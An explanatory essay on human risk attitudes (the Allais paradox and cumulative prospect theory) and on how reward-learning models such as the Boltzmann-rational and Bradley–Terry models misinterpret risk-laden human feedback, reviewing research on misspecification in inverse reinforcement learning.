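# Human risk attitudes and the models used to interpret human feedback

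## How people choose under risk and how machines read their choices

Developers often train AI systems on human judgement. A person, called the rater, demonstrates a task, picks the better of two answers or scores an answer. A learning program turns many such signals into a numerical reward, which the AI system (the "agent") then learns to maximise. Researchers call this reward learning.

You can infer what a rater values from their choices only if you assume something about how people's values lead to choices. Researchers in reward learning usually assume that the rater picks the option with the highest expected reward, with occasional random errors. But for seventy years, economists and psychologists have collected evidence that people facing uncertain outcomes react to the risk itself, mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, and often act as if small probabilities were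 larger than they are.

A mismatch between how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose is called misspecification. People's risk attitudes do not by themselves show that this particular mismatch is harmful. Even if it is, that would not settle whether a machine should handle risk the way people do. There is also a dispute over whether these attitudes are real preferences or mistakes. All of these arguments draw on the same two models, one from economics and psychology and one from machine learning.

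### Lotteries and expected utility

In decision theory, a lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. An 80% chance of $130 and a 20% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed $100, which has one outcome with probability 1. The simplest way to compare the two is by expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The gamble has a higher expected value, at $104.

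Expected utility theory keeps the averaging and changes what goes into the average. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, and a lottery is worth

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility theory in 1738. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms, showing that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function u. In the now-standard form, the most important condition is independence: if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to choose well given one's ends, and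 risk aversion is one of the four major challenges to it.

A person is risk-averse in money if they prefer a sure amount to a lottery with the same average payout, risk-neutral if they are indifferent, and risk-seeking if they prefer the lottery. Under expected utility, risk aversion in money is equivalent to having a concave utility function, one that flattens as the sums grow. For example, if someone's utility for money is its square root, a coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of $25. This person would therefore swap the gamble, worth $50 on average, for any sure sum above $25. The $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value equally to the gamble.

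Expected utility theory represents risk attitudes only through the curvature of the utility function. People who follow the theory can be as cautious as they like about money, but they must be risk-neutral about utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two coin flips. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, so both average 4.5. If the numbers are dollars, a concave utility function explains why nearly everybody would refuse the second flip. If they are utilities, anyone who follows the theory must be indifferent between the two.

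### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of questions to participants at a Paris conference on risk, among them some of the founders of expected utility theory. Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, published the argument a year later. The first question offers A or B, the second C or D, with sums in French francs:

- A: 100 million for certain.
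- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million, a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people pick A and then D. To see the trouble, set u(0) = 0, which the theory allows, and write out what each choice implies. Preferring A to B means

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), or 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500)

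Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100)

These contradict each other whatever numbers u assigns to the prizes, because they are the same comparison with opposite results. Making the curve flatter or steeper therefore doesn't remove the contradiction. A and B share an 89% chance of 100 million, and replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing gives C and D. Independence requires that the shared part not affect the choice, but it does for people who pick A and D, apparently because it makes the 100 million certain in A.

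Most of the people Allais asked in 1952 chose A and D, including Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, according to Bertrand Munier (quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *The Allais Paradox Revisited*, 2022). About 65% of the colleagues and students Allais asked later did the same. Allais did not think they were confused. Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2019) shows from the conference record that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and that only later generations turned it into an experiment about how people actually choose.

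The best-known version of that experiment is in *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked 72 people to choose, with imaginary money, between a sure 2,400 Israeli pounds and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The median family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. Of the respondents, 82% took the sure sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the chance of 2,500. At least 61% of the respondents made both choices, and each of them therefore contradicted expected utility theory.

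The Allais pattern is less general than textbooks suggest. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It appears when payoffs are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one (2,400 and 2,500 are about the closest anyone has tested). It tends to reverse when the riskier option splits its probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. In one laboratory study they discuss, with small sums at stake, only 5% to 8% of subjects violated expected utility in either direction. So "most people choose A and D" is true of Allais's own question and its close variants, but not necessarily of every choice a rater makes.

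### Cumulative prospect theory

The Allais choices conflict with how expected utility theory handles probabilities, and another of Kahneman and Tversky's problem pairs conflicts with how it defines outcomes. One group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds, then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In this group, 84% took the sure 500. A different group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. The final sums are identical in the two problems, either 1,500 for certain or a coin flip between 1,000 and 2,000. People evidently ignored the money they had already received and considered only the change from there.

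Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on this observation. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the outcome that counts as neither, and a curve converts each probability into the weight its outcome receives. The 1979 version could rank a plainly worse option above a better one. If the curve turns a 10% chance into a weight of 0.19 and a 5% chance into 0.13, a 5% chance of $100 plus a 5% chance of $99 gets a total weight of 0.26, because each probability is weighted separately. It therefore beats a 10% chance of $100, although it is never better and sometimes worse. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and discard such options before weighing the rest.

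Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fixed this with an idea from other economists. They applied the curve to cumulative probabilities (the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome) and took the differences between successive values. The resulting theory, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), has three parts.

The value function turns an outcome x, measured from the reference point, into a subjective value:

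v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

The exponent α sets the curvature. Below 1 it makes each further dollar count for less, in both directions, so the function is concave for gains and convex for losses. The factor λ is loss aversion, how much more a loss counts than a gain of equal size. (The 1992 model has separate exponents for gains and losses. Their median estimates came out the same, so one symbol will do.)

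The weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses, bend probabilities:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

For the values of γ or δ typical of people, which are below 1, the curve is shaped like an inverted S. It lies above the true probability for rare events and below it for moderate and likely ones.

The decision weights say how much each outcome counts in a lottery with several outcomes:

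for a gain x: π = w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of strictly better than x)

for a loss x: π = w⁻(chance of x or worse) − w⁻(chance of strictly worse than x)

The value of the lottery is the sum of π × v(x) over all its outcomes. If α, λ, γ and δ all equal 1, this sum is the lottery's expected value.

To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between lotteries and series of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. They used these choices to narrow down each lottery's certainty equivalent. The median estimates, which have since been widely used, were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

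An example from the same paper shows the decision weights at work. You roll a die; on an even number you win that many dollars, on an odd number you pay that many. Each face has a probability of about 0.17. With the median γ, the best outcome, $6, gets a weight of w⁺(1/6) = 0.24. The $4 gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) = 0.10, and the $2 gets 0.08. The overweighting goes to the extreme outcome, and middling outcomes lose by it. The weights of all six faces add up to about 0.87, which is legitimate, since decision weights are not probabilities and the theory treats gains and losses separately. (Roboticists who borrow the theory sometimes rescale the weights to add up to one.)

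The weighting curve also explains the Allais pattern. With γ = 0.61, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, whereas raising it from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005. The median parameters reproduce both majority choices in the 2,400-pound problems but fail with Allais's own sums. Under these parameters, 500 million francs is worth about four times as much as 100 million, so they predict that people will choose the riskier option in both questions. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to lotteries of at most $400, and there is no particular reason to expect a power function that fits those lotteries to hold at life-changing sums.

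Other signs also suggest that the four numbers are a rough summary. The median subject wanted a prize of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, which is where the rule of thumb that losses count double comes from, but the median parameters imply a demand of about $274. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and put their trust in its qualitative features. They also had no formal theory of how people set the reference point, so anyone applying their model has to supply it. The reference point is usually the status quo, but it can also be an expectation. For example, an unexpected deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the cheque still adds to your money.

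### The fourfold pattern

Value function and weighting function together produce the theory's most distinctive prediction. Consider a lottery with a single prize x, which pays off with probability p. Its certainty equivalent c is the sure sum with the same value:

c^α = w⁺(p) × x^α, so c = x × w⁺(p)^(1/α)

The person is risk-seeking in money when c exceeds the average payoff px, which happens exactly when w⁺(p) > p^α. For small p, overweighting is strong enough to satisfy this condition. For larger p the condition fails, because the weight drops below the probability and the curvature of the value function also favors risk aversion. For a single possible loss, λ multiplies both sides and cancels, leaving the same condition with w⁻ in place of w⁺. Here the condition implies risk aversion, because the person treats the possible loss as worse than losing its average amount for certain. With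 the median parameters, risk attitudes switch at a probability of about one in four for both gains and losses.

Here are the four cases for a stake of $100, with what the median subject said in 1992 and what the median parameters imply.

| Lottery | Average | Median certainty equivalent | Implied by the parameters | Attitude in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | risk-seeking |
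| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | risk-averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | risk-averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | risk-seeking |

People are risk-averse for likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk-seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. The same people often buy both insurance against unlikely losses and lottery tickets for unlikely gains, but a utility function that is concave everywhere can account only for the insurance. In the 1979 survey, 72% preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 pounds to a sure gain of 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

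The pattern held for individuals as well as for medians: Tversky and Kahneman found all four parts in 22 of their 25 subjects. They had paid a flat fee, so one might suspect that nobody was trying very hard. Against this they cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. For a 5% chance of a prize, even these students named a cash price averaging three times its expected value. (They showed little risk aversion for likely gains, however, perhaps because people asked for a selling price name higher figures than their choices reveal.)

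How cautious a subject was in one cell of the table only weakly predicted how cautious they were in the others, and the authors concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. This matters for anyone hoping to describe a rater with a single number. Individual answers were also noisy. When subjects saw the same lotteries again in a later session, the two sets of certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55.

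### A sure $100 or an 80% chance of $130

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, open with the choice between $100 for certain and $130 with a probability of 80%. People tend to take the $100, they note, although the gamble has the higher average. Under CPT, with the status quo as reference point and the median parameters, the sure sum is worth

100^0.88 ≈ 57.5

and the gamble is worth

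w⁺(0.8) × 130^0.88 ≈ 0.607 × 72.5 ≈ 44.0

The sure $100 wins comfortably. In dollars, the gamble has a certainty equivalent of about $74, some $30 below its average.

The weighting function accounts for nearly all of this effect, because it treats an 80% chance as if it were about 61%. If the probability stays at 0.8 and only the value function is curved, the gamble is worth 58.0, still slightly more than the sure option's 57.5, so the curvature alone does not change the choice. Loss aversion plays no part because neither option involves a loss.

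The preference reverses when the gains become losses. A sure loss of $100 has a value of −129.5 and an 80% chance of losing $130 has a value of about −109, so the modelled person gambles, even though the gamble loses $104 on average.

### Reward learning

A robot or language model that learns from people gets choices like these as data, often with no label showing that risk was involved. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general account of such learning that treats every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. To interpret the feedback, the designer has to specify what the options were and what machine behaviour each one stands for.

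Comparisons are the simplest case. The rater sees two pieces of behaviour and picks one. Each option represents the behaviour shown, and the choice is evidence that the chosen behaviour has the higher reward.

With demonstrations, the rater performs the task, and the learner treats the performance as a choice over everything else the rater could have done. Learning rewards this way is also called inverse reinforcement learning. A single demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the rater chose it over many alternatives at once, but nobody observes those alternatives. If the designer guesses them wrongly, the inferred reward will be less accurate.

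Even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down needs interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to what they expected. They therefore interpret a thumbs-up as choosing what the robot did, and a thumbs-down as choosing what the rater had expected it to do. This expectation is very close to a reference point, but their formula has no loss aversion, so falling short of the expectation counts exactly as much as exceeding it by the same amount.

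The same scheme covers a person who pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the robot off. In the paper's own simulated tests of which feedback to ask for, demonstrations were most useful at the beginning and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

What remains is the link from reward to choice. Almost all of this work uses the Boltzmann-rational model, also called noisy-rational. It makes the probability of picking an option proportional to the exponential of β times the option's expected reward:

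P(c) = exp(β × E[r(c)]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(c′)])

The sum runs over all the options c′. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the person's average reward is within some margin of the best possible reward. A wider margin means a lower β.

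For two options with rewards r₁ and r₂ the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published a method for paired comparisons in 1952:

P(1 over 2) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. To infer rewards from observed choices, the learning algorithm searches for the reward function that makes those choices most probable. The Bayesian version starts with a prior probability for each reward function and reweights it in proportion to how probable that function makes the choices. In recent systems the reward function is usually a neural network.

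Uncertainty about outcomes enters the model only through the expectation E. Kwon and colleagues write it as the sum of each possible reward times its stated probability, with no reference point and no distortion of the probabilities. The exponential is applied afterwards and describes errors in choosing, not risk in the options. When a rater compares two finished pieces of behaviour whose results are known, the expectation is just the known reward. It matters when the rater is judging a plan, a piece of advice, or a driver's decision to run a yellow light before anyone knows the outcome.

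When the standard model is applied to the choice between $100 and the 80% chance of $130, with dollars as reward, the gamble's expected reward is higher by 4. The modelled person takes the gamble half the time with β = 0, 60% of the time with β = 0.1, and about 98% of the time with β = 1. No value of β makes the sure $100 the more likely choice. But a learner that can choose its reward function can infer that reward is concave in money. If reward is the square root of dollars, the sure $100 scores 10 and the gamble averages 9.1. The standard model can therefore accommodate some risk aversion in money by attributing the caution to the person's values.

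For Allais-type choices even that way out is closed. Take the 2,400-pound problems again. Whatever the reward function, the difference in expected reward between the safer and the riskier option is the same in both:

0.34 r(2,400) − 0.33 r(2,500)

With the reward of getting nothing set to zero, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that the same share of people will choose the safer option in both choices. This is true even of a mixed population, because each person's probability of choosing the safer option is the same in both. Kahneman and Tversky found that 82% of people chose the safer option in the first choice and 17% in the second.

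Random error could explain more of the pattern in other choices. In another of their pairs, 80% of 95 respondents preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers cut both probabilities to a quarter, only 35% preferred a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, quartering the probabilities quarters the difference in expected reward, so choices should move closer to fifty-fifty. If we treat the respondents as a single noisy chooser, the share choosing the 3,000 option should fall from 80% to about 59%. Noise would then explain a good part of the drop, but not why the share fell below half.

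Economists still disagree about how much of the effect remains after allowing for noise. In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued that the usual test is biased when choices are random, and when they asked people to price the lotteries instead, they found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the pricing method is also biased. They propose a stricter test on choices, which counts only cases where the majority switches sides. Of 143 earlier studies, 41% pass it in the direction Kahneman and Tversky reported and 7% in the opposite direction, an imbalance that is hard to explain by symmetric noise. In the 2024 data, which cover a wider range of sums and probabilities, 10% pass in each direction. The result seems to depend heavily on which lotteries the experimenter picks.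 McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since mapped such choices over a broad range of lotteries and report regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains.

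## The view that a model of random error is good enough

Few researchers in reward learning think the Boltzmann-rational model describes people accurately. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that feedback varies with the rater's personality, expertise and setting, and changes over the course of an interaction, while the usual models stay fixed. They also say these models remain in use mainly because they keep learning tractable. It is much less clear how to learn a good reward from feedback once you accept that the feedback is biased.

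There are better reasons to use a model of random error than convenience. The model assumes less about people than it may seem to, and in several studies it gives usable results even for people who do not behave as it describes.

### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues base their derivation on an old idea of the economist Herbert Simon, that people don't search for the best option but settle for one that is good enough. The person's average reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε:

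Σ P(c) × r(c) = max r − ε

With three or more options, many patterns of choice meet this condition. The person might nearly always pick the best option and very occasionally a terrible one, or might often pick the second best. Jeon and colleagues select the pattern with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), which measures how evenly the choices are spread over the options. Their reasoning, which comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is that choosing a more concentrated pattern would mean assuming something about the person without support.

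To find the pattern, attach a multiplier to each constraint (β to the one on average reward, μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one) and set the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero:

−log P(c) − 1 + β × r(c) + μ = 0

Solving for P(c) gives the Boltzmann-rational model, in which P(c) is proportional to exp(β × r(c)). Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, which is negative for someone who does worse than chance.

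In the earlier choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, the gamble is worth $4 more on average. A person who takes the sure sum 80% of the time gives up $3.20 on average, more than the $2 that someone flipping a coin would give up. With dollars as reward, only a β of about −0.35 fits this behavior, so the derivation can describe this person only as someone who prefers less money. Reward learning normally restricts β to zero or above, and then the derivation can't describe this person at all.

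The derivation also gives less support to the model for comparisons than for demonstrations. With only two options, the shortfall ε already determines how often the person picks each, so maximising entropy adds nothing. The Bradley–Terry model gets its content from the further assumption that the same β holds for every pair the rater sees, and that assumption does not follow from Jeon and colleagues' argument.

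Still, it is hard to find a better description of someone when you know only how much reward they give up on average. One objection is that we also know something about the direction of people's errors when they face lotteries, and by Jaynes's own principle we should add this knowledge as another constraint. Defenders of the model can reply that the reward can already capture a good part of it.

### Putting risk aversion into the reward

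With a square-root reward, the Boltzmann-rational model could already account for someone who prefers the sure $100. More generally, if a rater follows expected utility theory apart from some noise, the learner can set the reward equal to the rater's utility, and the model fits exactly without an extra term for risk. The reward function must be able to be nonlinear in dollars, so this works with a neural network that sees the whole outcome but not with a reward that the designer has fixed as proportional to dollars.

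The same approach can account for some loss aversion. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate biased people by changing one part of the standard planning equation at a time. The equation values a situation by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Their loss-averse person passes every reward through a curve that flattens as gains and losses grow, and that multiplies losses by a constant. They note that this is equivalent to ordinary planning with a transformed reward.

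The difficulty is that the reward function needs access to the reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's two problems with 1,000 or 2,000 pounds handed over in advance, the possible final sums were identical, but the majority choices differed. No reward defined over final sums can fit both majority choices. A reward defined over changes since the gift could, but the designer would have to know that people were measuring gains and losses from the gift.

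So the absorption argument covers any attitude that amounts to maximising the expected value, under the true probabilities, of some function of the outcome the learner records. These attitudes include concave utility, and loss aversion when the reference point is known and recorded.

Probability weighting does not qualify. Consider a prize x that pays off with probability p, and nothing otherwise. A person who follows CPT values this at w⁺(p) × v(x), and the learner values it at p × r(x). For the two to agree, the reward would have to be

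r(x) = v(x) × w⁺(p) / p

This factor, w⁺(p)/p, depends on p, but a reward function depends only on the outcome. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the factor is about 2.6 when p is 5% and 0.84 when p is 95%. The reward for the same $100 would have to be 2.6 times its value to the person in the first lottery and 0.84 times its value in the second. The mismatch is detectable because the probabilities vary; if every lottery in the data had the same probability, rescaling the prizes would hide it.

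Probability weighting affects only judgments about uncertain outcomes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that beliefs about what was likely to happen have no bearing on a comparison of finished behaviour. A designer can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking raters about results instead of plans wherever possible.

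### Fitting β to the person

β might account for patterns in the feedback that the reward can't. Researchers often set β to 1 or another convenient value without measuring it, but Ghosal and colleagues measure it in a calibration phase. They tell the person which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. They then use that β to infer a reward they do not know.

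Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each of four colours had its own reward. The learner got 20 pieces of feedback for calibration and five for inferring the unknown reward. The result was scored by regret, which is how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the inferred reward. A regret of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than moving at random.

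When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, fitting β worked much better than using a default of 1, and about as well as knowing the true β. Other tests simulated people with systematic biases, for whom no value of β is correct. Fitting still helped with short-sighted people and with people who care mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. For someone with moderate levels of both biases, fitting β gave most of the benefit of a perfect model of the biases, reducing regret in learning from demonstrations from 0.37 with the default to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the perfect model.

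Ghosal and colleagues explain this by an asymmetry: overestimating β is a much worse mistake than underestimating it. Suppose the person's choice falls short of the best option, under the true reward, by some amount. They prove that the true reward then gives this choice a probability of at most

exp(−β × shortfall)

As the assumed β rises, the penalty that each human slip imposes on the true reward grows exponentially. A low β leaves many candidate rewards plausible, and the agent acts on their average instead of relying on one. Ghosal and colleagues call this behaviour risk-averse. Strictly speaking, the agent is still risk-neutral in reward, since it maximises an expectation over the candidates, and its caution only reflects how spread out they are.

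They also offer a proof that a low β does no harm when the person never errs, because the true reward then remains a best fit whatever β is. The proof omits the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim does not hold in general. Suppose two candidate rewards both favour the chosen option, one by 1 and the other by 2. With β = 1, the second makes the choice more probable (88% against 73%), so the learner will prefer it even if the first is true. However, the same option is best under both rewards, so the agent's behaviour need not be worse. This matches the simulations, where underestimating β barely affected regret but made the inferred rewards less accurate.

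A more serious worry is that a low β slows a wrong inference without changing its direction. Suppose a person values every dollar equally but, because of probability weighting, always takes a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130. The learner compares the true reward, under which the gamble is better by 4, with a rival under which the sure sum is better by 4. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by exp(4β). After five choices, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 485 million if β is 1, but only about 7 if β is 0.1. After fifty choices, the shift with β = 0.1 also reaches 485 million. A low β therefore limits the error only when there is very little data, as in the simulations, which used five pieces of feedback.

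Optimism is the simulated bias most like probability weighting, and it is also the one that fitting β failed to correct. Simulated optimists plan as if good outcomes were more probable than they are, and pessimists do the opposite. For both, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret grew with the strength of the bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β for optimists varied with the reward. For short-sighted people it was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a β from calibration carried over to new tasks. At extreme settings of optimism, no combination of β and reward fitted the behaviour well, and the candidate rewards all fitted about equally badly, so the data could not identify the true one. Probability weighting differs from optimism in that it exaggerates the chance of unlikely disasters as well as unlikely windfalls, but both biases distort probabilities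 and leave the rewards unchanged.

The study also tested seven human users, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, in the same kind of grid, with controls that sometimes slipped. Fitting β helped the learner learn from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a correct β helps it avoid the kind that people find hard to give. This qualifies Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are the best way to begin. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even when both had the same β.

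Chan and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion the year before. They ran exact inference on simulated people with a range of biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The second could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their horizon, and the learner concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. The assumed β in these tests was 10, however, so given Ghosal and colleagues' asymmetry, some of the damage may come from overconfidence rather than from having the wrong model of the bias. But Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still beat the Boltzmann-rational one, which gives less reason to model only random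 error.

### The exact condition

Simulations cover only the biases that researchers choose to simulate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead characterise every departure from the model that a learner can tolerate. They assume finitely many situations and actions and unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation. The learner then looks for a reward under which a Boltzmann-rational person would follow this policy.

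Their theorem concerns when the inferred reward is certain to have the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds if and only if, whatever the person's true reward, in every situation

- the person takes every action with some positive probability, and
- the actions the person takes most often are exactly the optimal ones.

The first requirement is a technicality that Skalse and Abate think most algorithms could do without. The second matters more, and it is surprisingly permissive. A person who picks the best action 40% of the time, a disastrous one 39% of the time and a decent one 21% of the time satisfies it. The learner treats more frequent actions as better, so it will badly overrate the disastrous action but still identify the best one.

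The guarantee covers only the best policies. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the learner can be wrong only about β. You would want this stronger guarantee for an agent that cannot reach the optimum and has to choose among imperfect policies. Even so, the random-error model is more robust than the older assumption that people act optimally, which fails under any departure from it.

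In a choice between two lotteries, the condition requires people to pick the one with the higher expected reward more than half the time. If reward is measured in dollars, people who prefer the sure $100 violate it, as did most participants in a cup-stacking experiment by Kwon and colleagues. The absorption argument offers a possible answer, since the sure $100 may have the higher expected reward if reward is concave in dollars.

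With the Allais pattern, the condition fails no matter what people value. Under any reward function, the difference in expected reward between the safer and riskier options is the same in both 2,400-pound problems, yet the majority chose the safer option in the first and the riskier one in the second. If we treat the respondents as one noisy chooser, the majority picked the worse option in the second problem if the safer option has the higher expected reward, and in the first if it has the lower. If the two are exactly equal, both options are optimal and should be equally popular, which they weren't in either problem. The failed condition removes the guarantee but does not show that the inferred reward is bad. And since Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais pattern is fragile, failures of this kind probably arise in only a limited range of the choices a rater might face.

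### Small errors about probabilities

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities the person has in mind, that is, how likely the person thinks each action is to lead to each result. If the learner has these wrong, the optimal policies are no longer guaranteed to be identical. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a nearly correct set of probabilities does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had supposed in 2023.

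The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite order, and at 0.5 they are about as unrelated as two randomly chosen rewards. If the learner's transition probabilities differ at all from the person's, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

A side bet shows why. Suppose the person thinks an action has an 81% chance of success, while the learner assumes 80%. The person's reward includes an extra 200 for success and a penalty of 800 for failure. At 80% these average out to 160 − 160 = 0, so for the learner the bet adds nothing to the action's expected value. At 81% they come to 162 − 152 = 10. The person acts as if the action were worth 10 more, and the learner has to attribute the 10 to something else. If the bet were a thousand times larger, the unexplained 10 would become 10,000, enough to outweigh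 everything else in the reward. Shrinking the error in the probability doesn't help, because a large enough bet can always produce the same gap.

It would be odd for anyone to care about huge stakes that almost exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one contrived pair of rewards is enough to destroy a guarantee. They add that ruling out such rewards in advance might restore it.

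Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, make the case for optimism. They have a worst-case result of their own: for any set of observed continuous actions, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and whose reward the learner nevertheless gets badly wrong. But this person has to have peculiar habits at precisely the observed actions. Under a smoothness assumption (the log-probability of each action must be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters), they prove that the average squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model. For mistaken transition probabilities, the gap in behaviour is in turn at most

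2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − d)²

Here Δ is the largest total difference between the true and believed probabilities for any action, and d is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Halving Δ halves the bound. For long tasks the bound is too loose to be reassuring, since a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the rest of the bound by 10,000.

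Hong and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than their bound. In grid worlds where the player slips 30% of the time, they simulated people who underestimate the slipping, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the underestimate grew. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the inferred reward improved steadily, and there was no sign of a small mismatch causing a large error.

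Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the smoothness assumption mostly unexamined, and that they measure error by the plain distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank every policy in opposite order. Both objections are fair against the theorem but weaker against the Lunar Lander result, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad and a small error in it is a small error in any sense that matters.

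### How close probability weighting comes

For a lottery with a single prize, probability weighting has the same effect on choices as an error about transition probabilities. A person who gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.61 chooses exactly like someone who maximises expected value and believes the chance is 61%. An error of 19 percentage points is very large by the standards of these theorems.

The likeness no longer holds when a lottery has several outcomes. Decision weights depend on how the outcomes rank, as in the die game, so a change in the person's rewards can change the ranking and therefore the probabilities the person seems to believe in. The 2024 theorem compares two fixed sets of probabilities, so it does not strictly apply to someone who follows CPT. This matters little, because such a person already violates the condition from 2023.

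For simple choices, it is easy to estimate how often they violate it. Suppose the prize has a reward of 1, the sure alternative has a reward of s, and the learned rewards already account for any curvature in the person's utility. The person takes the sure alternative when s is above w⁺(p), but should take it only when s is above p, so they choose the worse option whenever s lies between the two. With the median parameters and p at 80%, this happens when s is between 0.61 and 0.80. If s is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the person gets 19% of these choices wrong. Averaged over all values of p, the error rate is about 10%.

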